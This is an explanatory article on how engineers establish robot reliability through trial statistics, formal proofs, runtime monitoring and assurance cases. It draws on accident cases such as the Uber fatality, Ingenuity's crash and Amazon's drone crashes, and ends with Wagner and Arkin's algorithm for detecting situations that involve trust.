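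The team also ran a real wheeled robot for 18 episodes with the filter and recorded no collisions, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15 per cent. Without the filter, the robot collided in 28 per cent of episodes. It reached its goal in 61 per cent of episodes with or without the filter, and the proof did not cover reaching the goal. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't express requirements that depend on recognising objects, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table.

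### How many trials are enough

Engineers have to run a learned policy to find out how often it completes its task. To claim a 99 per cent success rate with 95 per cent confidence, they need 299 straight successes, by the same reasoning that gave fourteen for the basement robot.

A robot that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time passes n independent trials with probability 0.99ⁿ. The engineers need this to be at most 0.05, which means

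n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The same equation gives the highest failure rate that n straight successes leave open. It is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Straight successes | Success rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |
| About 300,000 | 99.999% |

A perfect record over 50 trials therefore shows only that the success rate is at least about 94 per cent. If each trial takes two minutes, including the time to reset the scene, 299 trials take about ten hours. The trials in the last row would take more than a year of continuous testing, which is why Corsi and colleagues consider testing alone infeasible for systems that need "five nines".

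When some trials fail, researchers usually report a confidence interval, a range of success rates reasonably compatible with the result. For ten trials, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists an interval of 49 to 94 per cent for eight successes and 72 to 100 per cent for ten. (This interval allows for errors in both directions, so its lower end is slightly below the 74 per cent in the table.) *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials per task for detailed comparisons, because at a success rate near 50 per cent the margin is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 trials, compared with about 30 with ten.

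*Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports that a new method assembled a gear on a real robot in 25 of 30 attempts, while the best of three alternatives succeeded in 11. The intervals for the success rates are 66 to 93 per cent and 22 to 55 per cent. Even this small sample shows a large improvement on this task, but anyone planning to use the method should allow for a failure rate as high as one in three.

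Long tasks need very reliable steps. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰). To reach 99 per cent overall, each step must succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time, and showing this for a single step takes nearly 3,000 trials. Showing 99 per cent reliability by testing the whole task takes only 299. Testing the whole task also catches failures that arise between steps, as when the robot grasps a cup at an angle that makes it impossible to put down.

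### Comparing two policies

Engineers can easily mislead themselves if they decide how many trials to run after seeing some of the results. Suppose they plan 299 trials and will claim a 99 per cent success rate if the robot never fails, but it fails once. A plan of 473 trials would have allowed one failure, so they run another 174, all of which succeed. This procedure gives a robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

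*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for comparing two policies that lets engineers check the results as trials proceed. The engineers first choose a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false conclusion, such as 5 per cent. Software then works out whether they should stop or continue for every possible score at every stage. It spreads the 5 per cent risk over all the stages, so the engineers can check the score after each pair of trials without exceeding that risk.

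The team compared two versions of a towel-folding policy, one from early in training and one from much later. The early version succeeded in 28 of 50 trials and the later one in 46. The team's sequential test would have identified the better version after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials the engineers had chosen. Across all the team's experiments, the test needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than the best existing sequential methods.

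Small differences are much harder to establish. In a task that required putting a carrot on a plate, OpenVLA succeeded in 76 of 100 trials and Octo, another generalist policy, in 68, but the statistical test was inconclusive. Snyder and colleagues calculate that if these were the true success rates, engineers would need to allow for about 500 trials of each policy. Robotics papers often use between 10 and 60, so many reported improvements of a few percentage points could be due to chance. An audit of results on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, found that many improvements were not statistically significant, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

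### From training rooms to new rooms

An engineer can't treat a policy's successes in the rooms where it was trained as ordinary trials, because training has fitted the policy to those rooms. She can keep some rooms out of training and test the policy in them, or she can use a PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), which corrects for the fitting.

Before training, she chooses a probability distribution P₀ over possible policies. Training changes this to a distribution P, and the robot draws its policy from P. If the N training rooms are independent samples from the same population as the new ones, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

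failure rate in new rooms ≤ failure rate in training rooms + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].

Both failure rates are averages over the policies in P. The term KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved the distribution. A policy that has adapted closely to its training rooms has a high KL term and receives a larger correction.

Suppose the robot fails in 5 per cent of 1,000 training rooms, KL is 10, and the engineer wants 95 per cent confidence. The correction is about 9 percentage points, so the failure rate in new rooms is at most about 14 per cent. If KL is 2,000, the correction exceeds 100 percentage points and the bound gives no information. Training a network with billions of parameters can easily produce a KL that high, unless the engineer trains only a small part of the network or uses other data to choose P₀. For a large policy, it is usually simpler to keep 299 rooms out of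 training and test the robot in them. If it succeeds in all of them, the engineer can claim, with the same 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of at least 99 per cent in rooms of that kind.

### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, but a simulator may be consistently too easy or too hard. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines whether many simulated trials and a few real ones can together give a valid confidence interval. One solution is to run some trials in both settings, from the same starting arrangement, and use the difference to correct the simulated results.

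For example, suppose a robot succeeds in 35 of 50 real trials and in 40 of the matching simulated ones, so the simulator overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points. If the robot then succeeds in 82 per cent of 5,000 further simulated trials, the corrected estimate is 72 per cent.

The estimate is more precise when the paired results disagree less often. If they disagree in 5 of the 50 pairs, the differences have a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for the real results alone, so the engineers need fewer than half as many real trials for the same precision. If they disagree in 11 pairs, the variance is 0.21 and the simulator saves no real trials. In practice the savings have been modest. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that one method of this kind saves up to a quarter of the real trials when the simulator predicts real outcomes well and none when it doesn't.

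Engineers can also run fewer trials by choosing each one for how much they are likely to learn from it. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes software that selects the next combination of camera angle, table height, wording and other factors this way. In a comparison based on more than 700 real trials for each of three tasks, the software typically saved 20 to 40 of the 100 trials allowed.

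### Evaluations of generalist policies

Toyota's evaluation is a good example of careful testing. Toyota trained generalist policies on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, fine-tuned them for particular tasks, and compared them with policies trained on only one task. The comparison used 1,800 real trials, with 50 per policy for each task and condition, and many more trials in simulation. The person running each real trial didn't know which policy was in control, and the order was random. The operator matched the scene to a reference image laid over the camera view so that every policy started with the same arrangement.

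The Toyota team found that fine-tuned generalists did better overall than single-task policies, especially in unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, the generalists were significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 when the team changed the conditions. Real robots also attempted five difficult new tasks, such as slicing an apple or fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle. The generalists had a significantly higher success rate on two of these and completed significantly more of the steps on four. On one task, setting a breakfast table, a generalist fine-tuned on 15 per cent of the available examples did better than a single-task policy trained on all of them.

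These results are better evidence about which training method to use than about whether to rely on a particular robot. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50 per cent so that differences would show, and notes that the absolute rates would change with the difficulty of the task and the number of examples. The single-task policy never set the table in 50 trials, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 6 per cent.

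Trials can also be scored wrongly. A separate group rechecked about 27 per cent of the team's real trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3 per cent of those. This hardly affects a comparison between success rates of 50 and 80 per cent. But an engineer who wants to show that failures are below 1 per cent would need more accurate scoring, because mistaken verdicts could outnumber the failures.

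The trials by Snyder and colleagues give specific success rates. The intervals below follow from their published counts.

| Task | Policy or condition | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | Early in training | 28 of 50 | 42–69% |
| Fold a towel | Later in training | 46 of 50 | 81–97% |
| Clean up a spill | Familiar towel and mug | 40 of 50 | 67–89% |
| Clean up a spill | Unfamiliar towel and mug | 14 of 50 | 17–42% |
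| Put a carrot on a plate | Octo | 68 of 100 | 58–76% |
| Put a carrot on a plate | OpenVLA | 76 of 100 | 67–83% |

None of these policies has been shown to reach 99 per cent, and only the later towel-folding policy has an interval entirely above the commander's threshold of 80 per cent. Other evaluations are harder to interpret. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, the RoboArena project ran thousands of trials at seven institutions but reported neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each policy.

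### What the trial statistics assume

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent and that future conditions come from the same mix as the tested ones. Snyder and colleagues state this assumption, but their towel-folding trials fit it only loosely. They repeated each of five starting arrangements ten times. If success depends mostly on the arrangement, the 50 trials provide little more information than five. *Physical AI* adds that trials may be correlated because they share an operator or a set-up.

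A similar problem affects claims about new objects. The spill trials with unfamiliar objects all used the same checked towel and tall cyan mug. They show convincingly that the policy does worse with that pair, but not how it would do with other towels and mugs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* therefore recommends counting objects instead of trials when a claim concerns unseen objects. For the commander, 299 successes in one well-lit training room would be weak evidence of how the robot would perform in basements, however small the calculated failure rate.

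More sophisticated methods make similar assumptions. Jeong and colleagues use conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past errors, to decide when to replace the operator's instruction with one that π0.5 is likely to follow better. They prove a limit on how often the system intervenes in cases where intervening would do harm. The proof assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold.

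The statistics also apply only to the version of the policy that engineers tested. The two towel-folding policies came from the same training run, yet one succeeded in 56 per cent of trials and the other in 92. Further training can make a policy worse. In one of the Toyota team's simulated tasks, turning a cup upside down, the generalist did substantially worse after fine-tuning. It succeeded in 33.5 per cent of 200 trials, and in 89 the robot never moved from its starting position. Strictly, engineers would have to start counting trials again from zero after an update. They could instead run a sequential comparison with the old version, but this is quick only if the two versions differ a lot.

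### Skills that report their effects

A robot can't tell from its success rate in earlier trials whether its current attempt is working. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, proposes that learned skills also predict what they will achieve, in a form that a planner can check. This "neurosymbolic" approach combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

Quartey gives the example of a robot that must bring a book from a table to a sofa. A planner represents the situation with true-or-false statements, such as "the robot is holding the book". Each skill has conditions that must hold before it starts and effects that should hold afterwards. The planner finds a sequence of skills in which the effects of one satisfy the conditions of the next. It can reuse the same skills for a new request, such as moving a vase as well, without a separate program.

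In traditional planning, an engineer writes these descriptions by hand and assumes that the skills behave as described. Quartey's PACTS skills use one network to generate a movement together with a prediction of its symbolic effects. If the network predicts that the robot won't be holding the book after a grasp, the planner can try again instead of sending the robot to the sofa with an empty gripper. The thesis tests PACTS on RoboMimic, a standard set of manipulation tasks, and on a task called PushBarrier. In the PushBarrier experiments, the planner recombined skills and recovered from deliberate interference.

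The thesis includes two other systems, LIMP and REALM. LIMP translates a verbal request into explicit constraints and locates the relevant objects, so a person can inspect how the robot has interpreted the request before it moves. REALM updates a three-dimensional model of the scene after the robot moves something, so the next plan doesn't start from an outdated map.

Detecting failures can make a long task much more reliable. In the ten-step task, each step succeeded 99 per cent of the time and the whole task about 90 per cent. If the planner detects nine in ten failures and the robot can always retry once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.9989, and the whole task succeeds about 99 per cent of the time. If the planner detects only half the failures, the task succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. Some failures, such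 as a broken glass, cannot be retried.

The planner can prove that its sequence is correct if the predicted effects are right, but those predictions come from a learned network, and engineers would again need trials to measure how often they are wrong. The same network also produces the movement, so an unfamiliar scene could make both wrong at once, and the robot might report that it is holding a book it has dropped. Quartey lists connecting predictions to observations as a direction for further work. A sensor in the gripper that measures whether the fingers have closed on something would be one way to check the predictions, since it doesn't depend on the camera or the network.

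## Why a proven guarantee can fail in the field

Proofs and trials both describe how a robot behaves under certain conditions. If the place where the robot works doesn't meet those conditions, the robot may fail even if the mathematics is correct. Accident reports on cars, drones and spacecraft show how this happens. Engineers had model-checked part of the software on one of the spacecraft, Deep Space 1. The other accidents involved ordinary engineering assumptions, but a proof about any of these machines would have depended on the same assumptions.

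### Requirements with gaps

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) notes that she was crossing outside a crosswalk. According to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian In Fatal Crash* (2019), investigators found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and it predicted her path wrongly. It identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely. The human operator supervising the car also failed to prevent the crash.

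A formal requirement can have the same gap. Suppose engineers write

G (person_on_crosswalk → F stopped).

A person who crosses elsewhere never makes the left side of the formula true, so a car that doesn't respond to her still satisfies the formula and would pass model checking. Someone has to compare the formula with how people actually cross roads to find this gap.

The commander's criteria for the basement also have a gap. They require the robot to finish within 1 metre of the biohazard, but a robot that drives into the container and breaks it open would still meet that limit.

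### Starting positions and worn parts

Li and colleagues found that many safety guarantees hold only for certain starting states. A safety filter, for example, can't prevent a collision if its software restarts when the robot is already too close to a wall to stop.

Small errors at the start can also grow. If the operator sets the basement robot down with its heading 3 degrees off, and the robot then drives 20 metres by dead reckoning, it ends up about 1 metre to one side of its intended path (20 × sin 3° ≈ 1.05). That uses up the whole distance limit before any other error is added.

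Wear changes the robot after engineers have measured it. If worn tyres reduce the diameter of the wheels by 2 per cent, the robot travels only 39.2 metres when its software counts 40. Recalibration removes this error but changes the numbers in the model, so the engineers should repeat the analysis. This takes minutes with VIPARS, but could take days if the guarantee came from 299 trials.

### Sensing and perception

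NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew on Mars 72 times, although its designers had planned for up to five flights. It estimated its speed by tracking pebbles and other features in images from a downward-facing camera. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) explains that engineers designed this system for flat ground with plenty of texture. By its last flight, in January 2024, the helicopter had reached steep, almost featureless sand ripples. About 20 seconds after takeoff, the software could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter landed with too much sideways speed, and all four rotor blades snapped. Investigators consider this the most likely of several explanations.

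The designers knew about the assumption, and it held for the flights they had planned. It failed because the mission lasted nearly three years instead of 30 days and took the helicopter to different terrain. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which engineers expect a system to work reliably. Operators may be tempted to use a robot outside its domain because it performs well inside it.

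An accuracy figure is also a poor way to state an assumption about perception, because some errors are much worse than others. The same workshop report describes a car that misreads a give-way sign. If the car takes it for a stop sign, it stops unnecessarily, but if it takes it for a 30 mph sign, it may drive into traffic. A guarantee that assumes "95 per cent of signs classified correctly" counts both errors equally.

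### Other road users

Waymo recalled its driverless cars because their software could incorrectly predict how an unusual towed vehicle would move. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes a vehicle whose rear wheels were turned so far that it didn't follow directly behind the truck towing it. Waymo corrected the fault with a software update to all the affected cars.

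Engineers can't list every unusual vehicle in advance. A proof could instead allow for any physically possible movement, but this makes the robot very cautious. If the vehicle ahead might move sideways at 1 metre per second, 3 seconds later it could be up to 3 metres to either side, nearly the width of a lane. A self-driving car that had to keep clear of this whole area could hardly ever overtake.

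### Timing

Ingenuity had a narrow escape on its sixth flight, in 2021. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* explains that the navigation software used each image's timestamp to predict where surface features should appear, then used any difference from their actual positions to correct its estimate of the helicopter's motion. About 54 seconds into the flight, the system lost one image, and every later image arrived with the wrong timestamp. At 30 images a second and a speed of 4 metres per second, a timing error of one frame would shift the helicopter's expected position by about 13 centimetres. The software kept correcting errors that didn't exist, and the helicopter swung back and forth by more than 20 degrees.

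The helicopter still landed safely, about 5 metres from its target. Nobody had predicted this fault, but the designers had given the flight controller a large stability margin, which protected the helicopter from timing errors, and the software ignored the camera during the last part of the descent. A proof that assumed correct timestamps would no longer have applied after the fifty-fourth second.

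### Software changed after verification

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones at a test range in Oregon cut power to their propellers in mid-air and crashed within four minutes of each other. One fell from 66 metres and the other from about 56. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that a software update had made the lidar sensors they used to estimate altitude more prone to error in rain, so the drones registered that they had landed. DroneDJ (2025) quotes investigators who also blamed an incorrect altitude reading from newly installed software.

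The previous model had two metal switches underneath that closed on contact with the ground, and it shut down only if two of its three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the new model. Claims Journal cites three people familiar with the matter who said the old arrangement might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting mislading and said it had found other ways to replicate the switches and that the new drone was safer. The three people's argument for the old voting rule is strong, because at 66 metres two working switches would have shown no contact with the ground, and the lidar alone could not have triggered a shutdown.

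The second crash also shows why engineers can't assume that failures are independent. Both drones had the same software and flew through the same rain. If each drone had a one-in-a-thousand chance of this fault on any landing, two failures in a row would be a one-in-a-million event only if the failures were independent.

The Deep Space 1 failure involved new code. In May 1999 the spacecraft was testing Remote Agent, a program that planned and carried out its own activities. The program stopped responding within 24 hours, as Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. Two of its processes each checked for a message from the other and went to sleep if there was none. A message arrived after one process had checked but before it fell asleep. That process missed the message, and both waited for each other indefinitely.

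Havelund and colleagues had found an error of exactly this form two years earlier, when they model-checked another part of the program. After that check, developers wrote the code that later failed in flight. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed this code's error, and McHale quotes a team member who said they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. By the formula for trials without failures, 3,000 successes show only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand under the timing conditions on the ground.

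Engineers can limit the work an update causes by giving each component a contract, a statement of what it assumes and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* recommends this kind of modular verification. If an updated component still meets its contract, the proofs about the other components remain valid. For the drones, the contract might have required the lidar's altitude error to stay below 1 metre in light rain, and the engineers could have tested the update against that requirement.

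### Which assumptions researchers state

Li and colleagues examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 to find out how often published guarantees state assumptions like these. Of the papers, 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about assurance during operation. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions, and gave each assumption one or more labels, for a total of 637 labels.

| Category | Share of labels | What it covers |
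|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | How the model simplifies the system, how accurate it is, properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Surroundings, people, faults, and tools such as simulators |
| Physical | 18.7% | Motion, motors, starting states, timing |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | Sensor noise and delay, reliability of detection |

The most common assumption label, at 35.5 per cent, was for the mathematical form of the model. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee (27 per cent of labels), followed by feasibility, performance and reliability. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees, although missing an obstacle is an obvious way for a robot to become unsafe. Papers seldom stated assumptions about neural networks and usually treated a network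 like any other mathematical function. When a guarantee that relies on a network fails, it is therefore hard to tell whether the network was responsible.

These figures may exaggerate the gap. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their broad label for model simplification may cover some assumptions about sensors and networks. Researchers short of space may also leave out assumptions they checked. The survey excluded research on interaction between people and machines, which partly explains why it found so few assumptions about human behaviour. Even so, most of the accidents above involved sensing, perception or timing. Although they aren't a representative sample, they suggest that researchers state too few assumptions about the parts of a robot likely to cause trouble.

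Li and colleagues recommend that authors say whether a guarantee depends on the starting state and, if it does, describe the set of allowed states and how the result changes with the size of that set. For sensing and perception, they ask for limits on noise, delay and missing data, and for minimum detection rates where safety depends on them. For neural networks, they ask for figures such as calibration error (how far the network's stated confidence differs from its accuracy) and the conditions in which the network works.

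Their remaining recommendation concerns uncertainty, which they suggest reporting in the form

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability covers chance events during missions, and the outer one covers luck in collecting the data. The basement robot's fourteen straight successes support a guarantee of this form, with α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05.

### Monitoring assumptions during a mission

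Once an assumption is explicit, a runtime monitor can often check it. Suppose the analysis assumed that the basement robot's wheels never slip by more than 5 per cent. The robot can compare its wheel and laser measurements of the distance travelled, and raise an alarm if they differ by more than that. Li and colleagues describe a guarantee that allows at most k missing sensor readings in any m consecutive readings, so the monitor only has to count missing readings. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a method that uses a single formal description of the environment both for model checking and as a monitor, which ensures that the monitor checks the same assumptions the model checking used.

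Some assumptions are much harder to monitor. Suppose a detector missed 5 per cent of objects in tests but misses 20 per cent in smoke. With 20 markers at known positions, the robot would miss about four instead of the expected one, which is a useful warning. In a basement with one biohazard and no markers, it cannot count what it missed. It could monitor the smoke instead if the engineers had included a sensor for it.

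False alarms are another difficulty. If a robot monitors ten assumptions and each monitor has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per mission, nearly 10 per cent of missions will have at least one. If every alarm aborts the mission, the robot's chance of success could fall from 0.85 to below the commander's threshold of 0.8.

Instead of aborting, the robot may still be able to continue under a weaker guarantee. Tumova and colleagues describe a simulated robot that is more certain of its position in well-lit areas than in dark ones. Its requirements include moving slowly whenever its uncertainty is above a threshold and staying in its starting area until the uncertainty falls, so it looks for better information before starting the harder part of its task.

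Tumova and colleagues also offer an alternative to guessing how strong a disturbance might be. For an underwater vehicle, they calculate the strongest current in which some control strategy can still meet the requirement. The operator can then compare this limit with that day's current to decide whether to launch.

If no version of the task remains safe, the robot needs a fallback. The workshop report mentions a mine-inspection drone that retraces its path and lands when it loses its signal. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that Amazon's newer drone makes an unplanned landing when it encounters unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, or, in rare cases, when several systems fail. It switches to vertical flight and scans the ground for a clear space.

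A fallback also depends on assumptions. The drone needs its sensors to find a clear space to land, so fog could both trigger the landing and make it dangerous. Amazon tests for this by simulating fog and blocked landing areas. In the Oregon crashes, however, nothing triggered a fallback, because the drones' software treated the wrong altitude as correct.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case organises the evidence about a robot, which may include proofs, trials, calibration records and monitor logs, to support a claim such as "this robot is safe enough to inspect this building". Engineers often draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each is supported by specific evidence.

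For the basement mission, the main claim might be that the robot will succeed at least four times in five. Three claims would support it: that the model predicts this success rate, with the VIPARS results as evidence; that the model matches the robot, with calibration and trials as evidence; and that the floor and light are within the assumed limits, with photographs and monitors as evidence. A reviewer can see that the VIPARS results support only the first of these. But the diagram can't show a danger that nobody thought of, such as the robot breaking the container.

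Assurance cases also go out of date. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite research finding that engineers mostly maintain them by hand and that this is costly and error-prone. They propose a framework that keeps the argument up to date during design, operation and later changes. They have built a tool for part of the design stage, a plug-in called PRISM2GSN for the programming environment Eclipse.

When an engineer saves the file that contains the requirements for the PRISM model checker, the plug-in runs PRISM, reads the results and generates a new argument. The argument has a main claim that the system satisfies the requirements and a smaller claim for each requirement, linked to its formula and result. The team demonstrated the tool on its hypothetical nuclear patrol robot.

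The "continuous assurance" is only partly automated. Changing the requirements file triggers a new argument, but updating the robot's code doesn't. Engineers have to manually link results from the team's other model checker, FDR4, and manually add labels for later monitoring after each argument is generated. The team hasn't built the monitors yet. In the full framework, a failed assumption or a confidence score below a set level, such as 0.95, would reopen the claims that depend on it. Each claim would also include an estimate of the cost of renewing its evidence, to help engineers decide what to check first.

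A regenerated argument can also repeat a mistake. The Caution-mode formula in the demonstration is weaker than its description, but the tool would still link it to a positive result. Other formulas produce only a number, such as the probability of completing the route, and don't specify how high it should be. Someone still has to set and justify that threshold.

### Standards and law

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its installation and use, including work alongside people. Safety functions such as an emergency stop must meet a specified reliability. Performance level d, a common requirement, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence by trials alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years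 with one robot. Manufacturers therefore rely on component failure data, designs with duplicate parts, inspections and tests.

The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive in January 2027. It requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space, and manufacturers to make it possible to record data about the machines' safety-related decisions. An independent body must assess any safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Someone who makes an unplanned change after sale, including to software, may take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk.

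Neither ISO 10218 nor the regulation requires formal proof or treats it as sufficient by itself. A manufacturer can include a proof in the technical documentation, where it would count as one piece of evidence among others. Some other standards give it a clearer role. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, lists formal proof among its verification techniques and recommends it most strongly at the highest safety level. In aviation, the DO-333 supplement allows developers to replace some software tests with formal analysis if they justify the assumptions behind it.

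Existing rules suit walking robots poorly because many of these robots fall over when their power is cut. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively. Nuclear regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States have jointly published principles for artificial intelligence. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that these principles call for more assurance where a system has more autonomy or could do more harm, and for documentation that engineers keep up to date throughout the system's life.

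### What verification costs

Remote Agent also gives some idea of how much work verification takes. Havelund and colleagues needed about 12 person-weeks to turn roughly 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model, and about one more week to check it. Each run of the model checker took 20 seconds or less. At the same rate, modeling a million lines would take nearly 80 person-years, and a model checker might not be able to handle the result.

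The check found five errors, which the developers thought testing would probably have missed. Testing found between 100 and 200 bugs over 18 months, and it also covers the whole machine, including parts that nobody has modelled. This is a good reason to test first, especially for errors that occur often, but a weak reason to rely on testing alone, since the error that stopped the spacecraft depended on a rare coincidence of timing that thousands of runs had missed.

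The effort needed for checking also depends on how narrow the question is. After the failure in flight, Havelund and colleagues tried to find the error without help from the people who had diagnosed it. They picked out about 700 suspicious lines, simplified them for the checker in about two hours, and found the error over a weekend. They already knew that something had failed, which helped, and they recognised the pattern from 1997. Tools that translate code automatically have since removed some of the manual work.

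*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* advises engineers to first ask which questions formal methods can best answer. For the basement robot, the rules for clearance and stopping are good candidates for proof because they are short, seldom change and could involve timing errors that tests may miss. The camera needs trials in real basements, with the dust, smoke and poor light that the commander expects. If money is short, the commander would probably gain more from another week of those trials than from a proof about the robot's route planner.

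## How a robot can test whether a situation involves trust

Even after more trials in real basements, the robot may sometimes have to rely on the operator's word that a red shape is the biohazard. How much her reliability matters depends on what the robot would lose if she were wrong. A mistake wastes a second or two if the shape is beside the robot's path, but could make the mission fail if the shape is at the far end of the room.

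Wagner and Arkin's definition of trust requires that a choice put one party at risk from another party's action, and they wrote an algorithm that detects this risk. It takes a table of payoffs and returns true or false. A robot can run it to find out whether it would be trusting a person, or swap the roles to find out whether a person is trusting it.

### The outcome matrix

An outcome matrix lists what each of two parties can do and what each gains or loses from every combination of actions. Wagner and Arkin took it from interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology that studies how people affect each other's rewards and costs. Game theory uses the same tables, but it usually assumes that both parties know all the payoffs and try to maximise their own, two assumptions that interdependence theory does not make.

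In the trust fall, Wagner and Arkin give the trustor these payoffs:

| Trustor's action | Partner catches | Partner doesn't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Lean back | 6 | −6 |
| Stay upright | 0 | 0 |

The numbers have no unit. They show that the trustor prefers being caught to not playing, and not playing to hitting the floor. The full matrix also contains the partner's payoffs, but the algorithm doesn't use them.

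### Five conditions

Let F be the trustor's payoff when it trusts and the trustee fulfills that trust, and B its payoff when it trusts and the trustee breaks that trust. If the trustor doesn't trust, its payoff is N₁ when the trustee would have fulfilled the trust and N₂ when the trustee would have broken it.

| Condition | In symbols | Trust fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The trustee does not act before the trustor | – | The partner can catch only after the fall begins |
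| 2. If the trustor trusts, its payoff depends on the trustee | F − B > ε₁ | 6 − (−6) = 12 |
| 3. If it doesn't trust, its payoff doesn't depend on the trustee | N₁ and N₂ differ by less than ε₂ | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 4. Fulfilled trust beats not trusting, which beats broken trust | F > N₁, N₂ > B | 6 > 0 > −6 |
| 5. The trustor believes that the trustee will probably come through | p > k | Depends on the partner |

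The threshold ε₁ is the smallest loss that counts as a risk, and ε₂ is the most variation an option can have and still count as safe. Condition 3 ensures that the trustor has a safe alternative and so a real choice. Condition 4 ensures that trusting is worthwhile only if the trustee fulfills that trust.

The algorithm checks the first four conditions in order and returns false as soon as one fails. With both thresholds at 6, the trust fall meets all four. The algorithm leaves out the fifth condition because it concerns the trustee rather than the situation, and a situation can require trust from someone who then decides not to give it.

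Wagner and Arkin say only that k must be sufficiently large. For a trustor that maximises its average payoff, and whose safe option always pays N, the matrix determines k:

k = (N − B) / (F − B).

For the trust fall, k is 6/12, or 0.5. Few people would lean back with only a 50% chance of being caught, so −6 probably understates how much they mind hitting the floor. With −54 instead, k would be 0.9. The algorithm returns true in both cases, so it can work with payoffs that are too rough for deciding whether to lean back.

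In the basement example, the payoffs could be the percentage chance of completing the mission. Suppose driving to the shape gives 95 if the operator is right and 15 if she is wrong, because little time would be left. A systematic sweep of the room gives 60 either way. With both thresholds at 20, conditions 2 to 4 hold (95 − 15 = 80 > 20, 60 − 60 = 0 < 20, and 95 > 60 > 15).

Read literally, Condition 1 should make the algorithm return false, because the operator speaks before the robot moves. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) instead requires that the trustor act without knowing how the trustee will act. This version suits the basement example better because the robot doesn't know whether the operator identified the object correctly, even though she has already spoken.

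### Five standard situations

Wagner and Arkin ran the algorithm on five situations from an atlas of social situations that psychologists had compiled. They set both thresholds to 6. The table gives the trustor's payoffs.

| Situation | F | B | N₁ | N₂ | Conditions that fail | Trust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 13 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | No |
| Competitive | 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 2, 3, 4 | No |
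| Trust | 12 | 0 | 8 | 4 | None | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 3, 4 | No |
| Chicken | 12 | 0 | 8 | 4 | None | Yes |

In the cooperative situation, the trustor gets at least 6 whatever it does, so it has nothing to lose by trusting. In the trust situation, both parties do best by cooperating, but each is safer not cooperating if it doubts the other. These two results match how people ordinarily use the word "trust".

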